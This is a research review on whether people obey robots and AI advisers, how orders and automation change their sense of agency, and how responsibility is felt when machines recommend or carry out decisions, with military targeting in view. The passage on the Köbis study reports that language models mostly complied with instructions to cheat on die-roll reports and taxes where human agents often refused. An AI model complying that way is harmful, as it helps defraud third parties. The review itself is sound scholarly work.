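People complied less with the robot in every experiment except the one with shocks. That exception has attracted attention because it is the only experiment in which participants thought they were hurting someone, but the groups were too small to show that robots and professors are equally persuasive. Two of the 20 people in each group withdrew. According to the news service Science in Poland, they stopped at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor, and both at the eighth with the robot. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. Nearly everyone also reaches 150 volts with a human experimenter, which leaves little room for a robot to do worse. The experiment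 does show that most people will give a stranger what they believe are painful shocks when a robot tells them to.

Participants also worked less hard for Pepper. SWPS University, where the experiment took place, reports that people supervised by the robot renamed an average of 224 files at 82 seconds per file, while those with a human supervisor renamed 355 at 23 seconds per file. A few very slow workers probably inflated the 82-second average, since renaming 224 files at that pace would take about five hours. In the radar task, by contrast, people found the vehicles just as accurately whichever coach they had.

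The cadets had all completed boot camp and initial military training, yet they gave the robots no more extra time than the civilians did. They gave more than twice as much to the human coach, a fellow cadet. The habit of following a chain of command does not seem to extend automatically to a machine, even one that is six feet tall.

### Who were the participants obeying?

In all these experiments, people ran the laboratory and put the robot in charge, so a participant who kept renaming files for Nao may have been trying not to let down the researchers. Cormier and colleagues wrote that participants might shift the role of authority from the robot to a person. Some participants may also have thought the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* likewise describes the experimenter as the "true" authority, who had only lent some authority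 to the coach. Several participants in the radar task complained that the coach's feedback wasn't very useful.

If people who obey a robot are really obeying a person behind it, they should comply more when they think a person is controlling it. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) compared a robot that seemed to act by itself with one that participants knew was remotely controlled. They found no effect of remote control or of the robot's body on obedience. About half of the participants continued the tedious task, and they obeyed a machine resembling a computer server about as often as the humanoid. The researchers suggest that obedience depends on how much authority people think the robot has.

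The server result gives some support for applying this research to targeting software, which has no face or arms. But *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young), the first report of these comparisons, had only 32 participants across the different machines, so one or two people could change a result considerably. Participants may also have been obeying the researchers behind the robot, even when it acted by itself. A better test would have the robot tell participants to continue while a human experimenter told them to stop. When two human experimenters disagreed in this way, 16 of Milgram's 20 participants stopped before the maximum shock.

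### Moral advice from an AI

The robot experiments measured how long people complied and how well they worked, not whether they felt less responsible. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, though they studied advice instead of orders. The team, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against what most people consider right. One group heard them from accomplices on a video call. Another heard them from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, but a hidden person was playing recordings. For a third group, the voice added a sentence or two of justification.

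The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The first two scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but the third was significantly higher than both.

Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often went along with the majority without agreeing. In both AI groups the figure was below 3 per cent. One participant who had heard the bare answers said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." This fits the idea that fear of confrontation keeps people obedient, and suggests that people who don't fear a machine's judgement follow it only when they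 are persuaded.

The researchers interviewed about 20 people from each group and asked whether the final answers had felt like their own. People who had heard the AI's reasons described them as a hint or a confirmation, but still considered the decision theirs. One said that "the authorship was mine". This is evidence against the claim that people stop feeling a decision is theirs once a machine has made a recommendation. It may not be reassuring, though, since people can feel that a decision is theirs without noticing how much the machine influenced it.

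The study is too weak to settle the matter. The researchers selected the interviews as illustrations, the dilemmas were hypothetical, and each group had only about 40 members. The paper also describes the script inconsistently. It calls the AI's answers deontological, meaning that they followed moral rules regardless of outcome, but one sample justification for an option is that it "preserves more lives". A label on a drone video is also more like the bare answers, which participants tended to dismiss as the errors of an undertrained machine.

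### Orders and recommendations

According to *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, obedience in Milgram's sense requires a legitimate authority and a demand that the person considers immoral. The person must also feel the conflict between the two and resolve it by complying. If an analyst sees a yellow box around a truck and believes the label, they feel no such conflict. If the label is wrong, the problem is automation bias, and Milgram's experiments do little to explain it.

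The obedience experiments become relevant when the analyst doubts the label and confirms it anyway. Even then, the pressure may come from people rather than the software. An analyst who rejects the label may have to explain why to a supervisor who wants more targets, and a commander may treat the system's output as the default, as Cummings feared hospitals would do with APACHE. The recommendation would then work much like an order, with a supervisor or commander available to insist on it.

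Having researchers in the background may make robot experiments more realistic, because military software also has people behind it. With researchers there, the experiments can support the view that people will follow a machine when an institution they respect has put it in charge, but they give much less reason to think that people would treat the software as an authority without that backing. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a computer that the Army had trained them to trust, so it is hard to tell whether they were obeying the computer or the Army.

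## The sense of agency under orders and automated suggestions

Obedience experiments show what people do under pressure, but not whether their actions still feel like their own. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Self-reports of it can be unreliable, because someone who has just hurt another person has a reason to say "I was only following orders" whether or not it felt that way. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that participants can't easily distort, and the most popular one relies on how people judge time.

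### Measuring agency with a key and a tone

People tend to judge the gap between a key press and a tone shortly afterwards as shorter when they press the key themselves than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, makes their finger move. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers press one of two keys and then write down how long they thought it took for a tone to sound. The true delay was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, each equally often, for an average of 500. Volunteers' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose the key themselves and 487 when another person ordered them to press a particular key. This 50-millisecond difference is the measured loss of agency.

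The useful comparison is between the same person's estimates in the two conditions, because people are poor at judging fractions of a second and some prefer low numbers. The difference between conditions varied from person to person. If it followed a bell curve, about three in four participants would have given longer estimates under orders, and the rest would have given equal or shorter ones.

### What orders do to the person who obeys

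The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar began this line of work with *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016). The harm was real, unlike in Milgram's experiments. Two volunteers took turns as agent and victim, so both knew what the harm felt like. One group of agents could take money from the victim, and a smaller group could give the victim a painful electric shock. Either act increased the agent's pay. The agent chose freely in some trials, and in the others the experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

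Estimates averaged 370 milliseconds under free choice and 437 under orders. The estimate under orders was close to that in a control condition with passive movements, and the researchers concluded that people experience actions under orders "in some ways as if they were passive". Their second experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because participants rated their responsibility at 35 per cent under orders, about twice the 18 per cent for passive movements, though far below the 87 per cent when free. The brain's early electrical response to the tone was also weaker under orders.

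The estimates grew longer even when participants were ordered not to cause harm. This suggests that the effect comes from having someone else choose and has little to do with guilt. The researchers call it a "coercion effect", though nobody threatened the participants.

In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 25 people in a brain scanner. The effect on timing disappeared, though participants still felt much less responsible under orders. The timing effect may have disappeared because the orders came as recorded speech instead of from someone standing beside the participant, but 25 people who did the task outside the scanner still showed a timing difference of about 16 milliseconds.

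| Experiment | Estimated delay, free choice | Estimated delay, under orders | Felt responsibility, free choice | Felt responsibility, under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first | 370 ms | 437 ms | Not reported | Not reported |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second | 366 ms | 424.5 ms | 87% | 35% |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first | 437 ms | 487 ms | 89% | 41% |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second | 372 ms | 413 ms | 83% | 37% |
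| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | 427 ms | 426 ms | 855 points | 316 points |

The drop in felt responsibility is large every time, while the effect on timing ranges from 67 milliseconds to nothing.

The second 2018 experiment is the most relevant to decision-support systems, although it was not designed to study them. In the free-choice condition, an instruction to shock or not to shock appeared on the agent's screen, but the agent could ignore it, so it was in effect a recommendation. Agents went against it about a third of the time and rated their responsibility at 83 per cent, close to the 89 per cent reported in the first experiment by agents who saw no instruction. When agents had to follow the instruction, the rating fell to 37 per cent. Losing the option to refuse seems to have reduced their sense of responsibility far more than being told what to do.

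This result counts against Cummings's expectation that people shed responsibility while they still have the authority to refuse. But the instruction came from another volunteer, who knew nothing the agent didn't know. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a truck has some reason to think the software has detected something, and may feel less free to overrule it.

### Commanders and intermediaries

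In 2018, Caspar and colleagues tested whether giving orders increases a person's sense of agency, as obeying them may reduce it. Groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the first experiment, the commander either watched the agent choose or told her what to do. Her estimates of the delay averaged 475 milliseconds when she watched and 477 when she gave orders. The researchers calculated that such data were about four times as likely if giving orders made no difference as if it did. Participants averaged 437 when they acted freely as agents, so commanding felt more like watching than like acting, at least by this measure.

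The researchers call this "socially pessimistic" because neither person seems to experience agency over the harm. However, the commander was estimating a delay that began with someone else's key press. The second experiment partly fixed this problem by having her send orders with her own key and estimate the delay from that press. Her estimates were again no shorter when the agent had to obey than when the agent could refuse, but the delay now included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable.

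The commanders' own reports are much less pessimistic. They rated their responsibility at 82 per cent in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second. The researchers suspect that commanders knew they should feel responsible and answered accordingly. That may be so, but the same doubt could apply to the low ratings from people under orders, who knew they had an excuse.

In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they gave more as free agents, 36.3 against 31.3, which the researchers had not predicted. Their explanation is that free agents became harsher because victims in the second experiment could not tell whether the agent or the commander had made the decision, so agents could hide behind the instruction. If they are right, a review chain can offer its members the same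 cover, since people outside it rarely know who approved what.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added a human or a simple robot between the participant and the victim. Participants sent an order to shock or spare the victim. They either made the decision and had a human carry it out, made the decision and had the robot press the button, or only relayed the experimenter's order to a human. Estimates of the delay did not differ between the three conditions. Felt responsibility was 86 per cent for commanding the robot, 76 per cent for commanding the human and 56 per cent for relaying an order.

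The researchers suggest that people find it harder to pass responsibility to a robot, which seems to have no intentions of its own. The brain's response to the victim's pain was also stronger with the robot than with the human. But in the paper's other experiment, which used a brain scanner, the first two ratings were almost identical, at 82 and 81 per cent, so the robot's effect is uncertain. The robot also only carried out decisions, whereas a targeting system contributes before the person decides. People may find it easier to share responsibility with a machine that proposes the act.

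The timing result is hard to interpret because participants never gave the shocks themselves. The researchers acknowledge that agency might have been equally low or equally high in all three conditions. They also had usable timing data from only 28 of 48 participants. The analysis left out many of the others because they had ordered almost no shocks or almost nothing but shocks, though their data would have been especially informative.

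Among those who remained, participants with longer estimates chose to order more shocks, and so did participants who felt less responsible. Little other evidence links either measure to behaviour. These results do not show whether people who feel less responsible are readier to cause harm or whether people who have caused harm play down their part in it.

### Soldiers and cadets

Most of these participants were students with little practice in taking orders. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave the shock task to 38 junior officer cadets and 39 civilian students. The civilians gave longer estimates under orders, as before, but the cadets' estimates hardly changed. It made no difference whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders. In a second experiment, neither junior cadets nor privates changed their estimates under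 orders, but senior cadets, who were nearer the end of their training, gave longer ones, as the civilians had.

The timing data show that orders made little difference to junior cadets' sense of agency, but not whether it was constantly low or constantly high. To make groups comparable, the researchers subtracted each participant's own average from that person's estimates. Anyone whose estimates are the same in both conditions therefore scores close to zero in both, whether they felt full agency or hardly any. As a result, the data do not establish the researchers' conclusion that working under a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may restore it.

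The brain recordings do not have this problem, but they give mixed support to the idea that officer training helps. Senior cadets had a stronger response to the tone than privates in both conditions, but junior cadets did not differ from civilians. The groups were also different people tested once, not the same people followed through training.

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) studied refusal in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*. They scanned the brains of Belgian officer cadets and compared 53 of them with 56 civilians who had done the same task earlier. The experimenter explained that participants were free to disobey, then in each of two runs told them to shock a victim 80 times and to hold back 40 times. The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians, and when they refused to give a shock, their sense of agency was lower than that of civilians who refused.

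If this result holds up, an officer who rejects a target may feel less agency over that decision than a civilian would. This would matter for review chains, which depend on people's willingness to say no. Some brain regions involved in understanding other people were active in both groups, but cadets relied more on the right side of the brain when refusing and civilians more on the left and middle. The researchers suggest that cadets responded more to the victim's feelings, while civilians reasoned more about the victim's point of view. This is a guess based on where the activity occurred, since the same region can serve several purposes.

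Cadets may also have refused less often because their shocks raised money for charity. Each shock earned five euro cents, which civilians could keep. Cadets weren't allowed to earn extra income during working hours, so their money went to a charity they chose.

### Sharing a task with a machine

Automation usually takes over part of a task without ordering anyone to do anything. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert pilots. Participants watched a simulated aircraft and changed its course when another aircraft got in the way. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the third level, the computer also set the heading,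 and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while they watched.

Participants then estimated how long it took before a message showed whether the conflict was resolved. Their estimates grew longer with each level of automation, and their ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre fell. At the first three levels, the person's last action was always the same button press, so taking away the earlier decisions seems to have changed how the press felt. Pressing a button to accept a manoeuvre that the computer has chosen and set up is quite similar to approving a target that software has found and placed in a folder.

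Within each person, the two measures were strongly correlated, at −0.84 on average. This is weak evidence of a link between them, since each correlation used only four points, and any two measures that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly. The ratings were also accurate, because participants did contribute less as automation rose. Automation had no significant effect on estimates at the shortest delay, three-quarters of a second.

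The number of options may be part of the explanation. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most actions to choose from and weakest when they had only one. An analyst who can only confirm or reject a label has few options, and under time pressure may feel there is only one. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed that losing this sense is one reason operators struggle to take back control when automation fails.

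*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studied people who gave instructions to a computer. In the main experiment, 50 people played a simple online game. They pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and an on-screen character moved that way to win or lose points. Sometimes participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

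Participants showed binding between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. Yet when asked whether they had caused the character to move, those who had chosen the direction mostly said yes, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said no. So people could judge that they had caused an outcome without showing binding. This might apply to a commander who orders an attack from the same screen that displayed the proposal.

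The lack of binding is weaker evidence than it seems. The second gap started with the computer's voice rather than with anything the participant did. The researchers also adjusted the estimates for the length of each gap in a way that centres them around zero, so a shorter-than-average result for one gap almost inevitably means a longer-than-average result for the other. The experiment shows that binding was weaker for the final outcome, but it may not have been absent. However, the researchers report a similar pattern without the adjustment.

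### Cadets with an AI adviser

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) decided whether to launch an attack. They played drone operators on a battlefield and made each decision given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. One of the three kinds of case posed a moral problem. The cadets completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. This is much closer than the shock experiments to the situation Cummings described, in which a person is free to make a military decision and a machine gives advice.

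The advice influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets also reported less responsibility when they had an AI of any kind, which supports the claim that a machine's recommendation makes a decision feel less like one's own. Even the cautious adviser had this effect, which suggests that people can feel less responsible without a machine urging them to attack. But a decision that the AI influenced was, in a sense, partly the AI's doing, so the cadets may have been describing the situation accurately.

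The implicit measure of agency was higher in morally difficult cases than in easy ones, and cadets claimed less responsibility when they had an AI than when they did not. Because these are different comparisons, they do not show that AI made cadets feel more in control. Both effects could occur in the same cadet. A hard case might absorb the cadet's attention and make the choice feel very much their own, while having an adviser still reduced the share of responsibility they accepted for it.

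Timing and ratings can differ like this for several reasons. Didion and colleagues distinguish between a feeling of agency, which arises during the act, and a judgement of agency, made afterwards. The judgement can draw on things that the feeling cannot, such as who had the better information or what the rules say. For example, an analyst might agonize over the shed because people seem to be living next to it. Pressing "confirm" might feel intensely deliberate, but an hour later the analyst might still reason that the software found the target.

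The same person may also give different answers to questions about cause, control and responsibility. Caspar and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone riding an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows that they are causing its movements but feels little control over them. And people can adjust a rating to make themselves look better, which is much harder to do with an estimate of time in milliseconds.

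### Does binding measure agency?

Many researchers now doubt that binding has much to do with intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reviews experiments that found comparable binding with and without intended actions, and notes that any effect of intention was rather small. The main rival explanation is that people expect causes and effects to occur close together, so they judge the gap between two events as shorter once they believe that one caused the other. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* expresses this mathematically, with an estimate of the gap that shifts towards the delay a person expects between a cause and its effect. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports that binding disappeared in an experiment that led people to believe the two events were unrelated.

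*The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes an experiment with children and adults that separated the two explanations. Participants judged delays between unrelated events, between an experimenter's action and its effect, and between their own action and its effect. Their estimates were longest for unrelated events, shorter when the experimenter caused the effect, and shortest when the participants caused it themselves. So causation alone produces binding, and one's own action strengthens it.

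Caspar and colleagues can reasonably reply that in their experiments the participant presses the key and causes the tone whether or not someone has given an order, so causation itself cannot explain a difference between the conditions. Beliefs about causation still could, because a person who obeys may see the experimenter as the real cause of what follows. Attention could also explain the difference. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* lists it among the factors that may affect binding, and people who must choose probably attend more closely than people who only have to obey. In the 2021 experiment, participants took about a fifth of a second longer to respond when they were free to choose.

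The strongest evidence comes from comparisons in which the same person performs the same action with the same effect, and only the freedom to choose differs. These comparisons support the modest claim that orders often change how people connect their actions with the results. The claim that nobody in a chain of command feels agency is much weaker, because it rests on comparing people who pressed the key with people who watched or gave orders. Berberian and colleagues' result falls somewhere in between. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets it as a weaker perceived link between the action and its effect, and the timing may not show anything more than that.

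The ratings of responsibility do not depend on this dispute. When people had to carry out an order themselves, their ratings fell by more than half in every experiment in the table that reports ratings, though the drop was smaller when they only relayed an order. The ratings have the opposite weakness, because participants know what each answer implies about them. Someone who has followed an order to give a shock knows that many people would blame the person who gave the order, and may be reporting that opinion instead of their own feeling of responsibility.

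## How responsible people feel after following a machine's advice

In most of the agency experiments, someone else told participants what to do. But an officer who receives a target from a decision-support system can usually reject it. The cadets who reported feeling less responsible when they had an AI adviser could also reject its advice. Other researchers have studied people after a machine narrowed their choices, shared a decision with them or took it over.

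In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second flight videos, each with a sound that warned of a critical situation, such as bad weather. Six actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could pick any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI always left the correct action available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

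People who had only one action to pick felt much less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

But nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash. People with two or more actions had no way of knowing this, because they could try only one, and may have blamed themselves for not picking another that would also have failed. A second button can apparently make people feel more responsible without giving them any more control. (Whether a single available action amounts to a choice at all is a separate problem.)

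The one-action group also decided faster and got more of the first nine situations right, unsurprisingly, since the only action they could pick was the correct one. This result reflects the AI's accuracy and doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible make more or fewer mistakes. If the AI had left only a wrong action, they would presumably have done worst. The one-action group rejected every action 22 times in about 700 decisions, compared with 6 to 11 times in each of the other groups. But rejecting every action never saved the drone, whereas an analyst who rejects a target can prevent a strike.

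If people displace responsibility onto a machine, the one-action group should have held the AI more responsible. Faas and colleagues report this result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that ratings of the AI did not change between conditions, but in the results section they report a significant difference overall (p < 0.01) and between the groups with one action and six. They do not state in the text which of those two groups rated the AI as more responsible. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ.

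### Contributing less and feeling less responsible

People might feel less responsible after using a machine simply because they contributed less. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with a formula for a person's share of a decision:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's output. The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable the person's choices are, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the machine's output. The share is 0 if the person always does what the machine indicates, and 1 if the machine's output has no bearing on the person's choice.

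Suppose that software labels half of all buildings as military, and an analyst agrees with 90 per cent of both its military and its non-military labels. H(X) is then 1 bit and H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the analyst's share is about 47 per cent. If the analyst agrees with 99 per cent of the labels of each kind, the analyst's share falls to about 8 per cent.

In two laboratory experiments, participants sorted items into two categories with the help of automated aids of varying quality. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual shares of responsibility and with their own ratings of their contribution. The one systematic exception was that people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid relied on it too little (the opposite of automation bias), and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

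These results suggest that people can judge fairly well how much they contributed, so a low rating is not necessarily an excuse. However, the formula would give a score close to zero both to a careless analyst and to a careful one who checks every label and agrees because the software is right, although only the careful analyst would catch a mistake. The ratings also covered only how much people felt they had contributed to the result, not how accountable they felt for it.

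### Sharing a choice with a computer

In an economics experiment reported in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), 399 people played a game for real money. A decider could either take €12 and leave another person €2, or give them €10 each. Some deciders chose alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the unequal split then took effect only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier round. After choosing, but before learning the result, deciders rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100.

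People who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Ratings were about 2 points lower still when the partner was a computer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People with a computer partner therefore felt about 16 points less responsible than those who decided alone, although Kirchkamp and Strobel do not report a test of that comparison.

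The other results were mostly null. Deciders expected to feel about equally guilty for an unequal split in all three versions. They chose an unequal split least often when alone and most often with a human partner, but the differences were not significant. Deciders did feel 19 points more responsible for the second person's payment when a computer made that person's decision, which makes sense because the second person then had no say.

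The abstracts of this work conflict. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in a conference paper also called *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", while the 2018 abstract reports none. The detailed results support an intermediate claim, that sharing a decision lowers felt responsibility but the kind of partner makes little difference.

As in a review chain, the harmful outcome in this game needed everyone's agreement, so either decider could prevent it alone. People still felt less responsible when they shared the decision. Their lower ratings were partly accurate, since someone who chose the unequal split could not bring it about without the partner.

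Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people took more responsibility for a team's error when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Participants imagined processing bank loans with an AI or a human colleague, then read that an audit had blamed their team for a serious error, such as discrimination. They divided responsibility between themselves and their teammate on a slider from 0 to 100. Across three experiments, the difference was 7 to 10 points. In the first, participants assigned themselves an average of 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one.

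Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to how little autonomy people think an AI has. They argue that people see it as carrying out instructions within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. Their evidence for this came from a fourth experiment, in which participants judged an employee instead of themselves. Outside observers may reason similarly. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one.

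The bank participants made no decisions and only imagined the harm, so their answers may reflect what they thought a decent employee ought to admit. They also divided responsibility on a single slider, so assigning less to the AI meant taking more themselves. More importantly, Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague and had no group that worked alone. Someone could take more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague and still take less than if they had decided alone. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, people who decided alone felt the most responsible.

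### Handing the choice over

Delegating hands over at least part of the decision, while someone who follows advice still makes it. An officer who approves a target that software nominated is following advice. A commander who sets priorities and lets software build the target list is closer to delegating.

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, had people divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. This made the experiment much longer, yet about 35 per cent did it, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. In a control condition, Tontrup and Sprigman replaced the AI with an ordinary computer program to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from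 the effect of having any intermediary.

People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from the rest. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were keener to use it, so selfishness among its users is less likely to explain their smaller gifts. They conclude that involving the AI made keeping the money feel less wrong. This is plausible, though they inferred it largely from how much people gave.

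In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a study by two economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 5,639 participants with nothing to gain chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also leave the choice to someone or something else, but then they would never learn the outcome. In the first experiment, with 800 people, most of them students, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7 per cent when it was another participant. The figures were 28 and 18 per cent in larger samples from Germany and the United States.

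In the larger samples, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible than people who decided for themselves, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was slightly wider when they delegated to an AI. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

In the first experiment, far more people delegated to the AI than to a person, and this seems to be mostly because they thought the AI would choose better. That complicates the idea that people use AI to escape responsibility. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent wrote that it would make a better decision and 19 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent gave the first reason and 44 per cent gave the second. Because the second group was much smaller, the number of people who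 wanted to hand over responsibility was similar in both, at about 13 with the AI and 12 with a person.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Ratings did not show this difference when the delegate was a person. The AI was the same in both cases, so the higher rating looks self-serving, but the difference is only 0.18 points, and most of the participants' confidence in the AI may have been sincere.

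*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a machine to do it by writing a rule for each number, picking a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

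| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for a machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. People cheated most when they did not have to tell the machine explicitly how to cheat. This is somewhat relevant to targeting, because a commander who ranks rocket stocks near the top of the guidance also sets a goal and leaves others to fill in the details.

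Köbis and colleagues found that participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, participants intended the machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and the human agent 85 per cent, a small but significant difference. Human agents often refused to cheat fully when asked, while the language models mostly complied.

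These figures measure how often people cheated, not how responsible they felt. The researchers asked many questions about moral emotions afterwards but found no clear interpretation of the answers. When people used the dial, they may have felt less guilty, or they may have felt just as guilty but thought they were less likely to look dishonest to others.

### Three months with a robot adviser

The experiments above were short, and few participants had any reason to know or trust the machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with intelligence gathering, threat analysis and target validation in simulated operations.

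The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, with four million. After they had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths, and 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again.

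The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the person, but the group advised by a person was small. Some cadets might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked them again, and there was no group without advice to compare them with. By the end, 19 cadets favoured civilians more than they had at the start and one favoured them less. Since everyone heard the case for protecting civilians last, this may only reflect the order of the advice.

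In their written explanations, cadets rarely said that they were just following the adviser. Such statements never made up more than 8 per cent of responses, and were about as rare with the robot as with the human. Most cadets gave their own reasons, such as the number of deaths or a soldier's duty to protect civilians. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Many cadets were influenced by advice but still presented the decision as theirs, as did people who heard moral advice from an AI in the Sberbank experiment.

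This counts a little against displacement, but Tossell and colleagues did not measure how responsible the cadets felt. A cadet can give good reasons for a choice and still feel that the adviser shares responsibility for it. Cadets also learn that officers are expected to justify their decisions, so "the robot told me to" may have seemed an unacceptable answer.

### How closely do these tasks resemble approving a strike?

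These experiments differ from approving a lethal strike in what the machine did, who could be hurt and what the participant could gain.

| Experiment | The machine's part | Who or what could be harmed | Participant's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | Removed options it classed as unsafe | A simulated drone | None |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Made one of two choices | A person who could lose €8 | €2 |
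| Tontrup and Sprigman | Carried out a payment | A stranger who could receive less | Up to $10 |
| Hüholt and Szech | Chose a donation | Children who might miss out on aid | None |
| Köbis and colleagues, die rolls | Reported the results | Whoever paid for the experiment | A few cents per roll |
| Tossell and colleagues | Recommended an option | Imaginary soldiers and civilians | None |

The drone task most resembles using a real targeting machine, because people had to respond to a machine's judgement under time pressure. The cadets' training is closest to that of the people who would use one, but neither group expected anyone to get hurt.

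The money games may be misleading because someone who wants to keep $10 has a selfish reason to look for an excuse. An officer would not have that motive, and one who thinks a strike is lawful may not want an excuse. But an officer could have other motives, such as pleasing a commander who wants more targets or avoiding the dread of having killed the wrong people.

Real consequences might also make people more willing to delegate to a machine. When Hüholt and Szech made the donation real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent, while delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 per cent. If this pattern extended to lethal decisions, hypothetical experiments would understate how much people want to leave such decisions to a machine. However, a choice between two good charities is weak evidence about lethal decisions.

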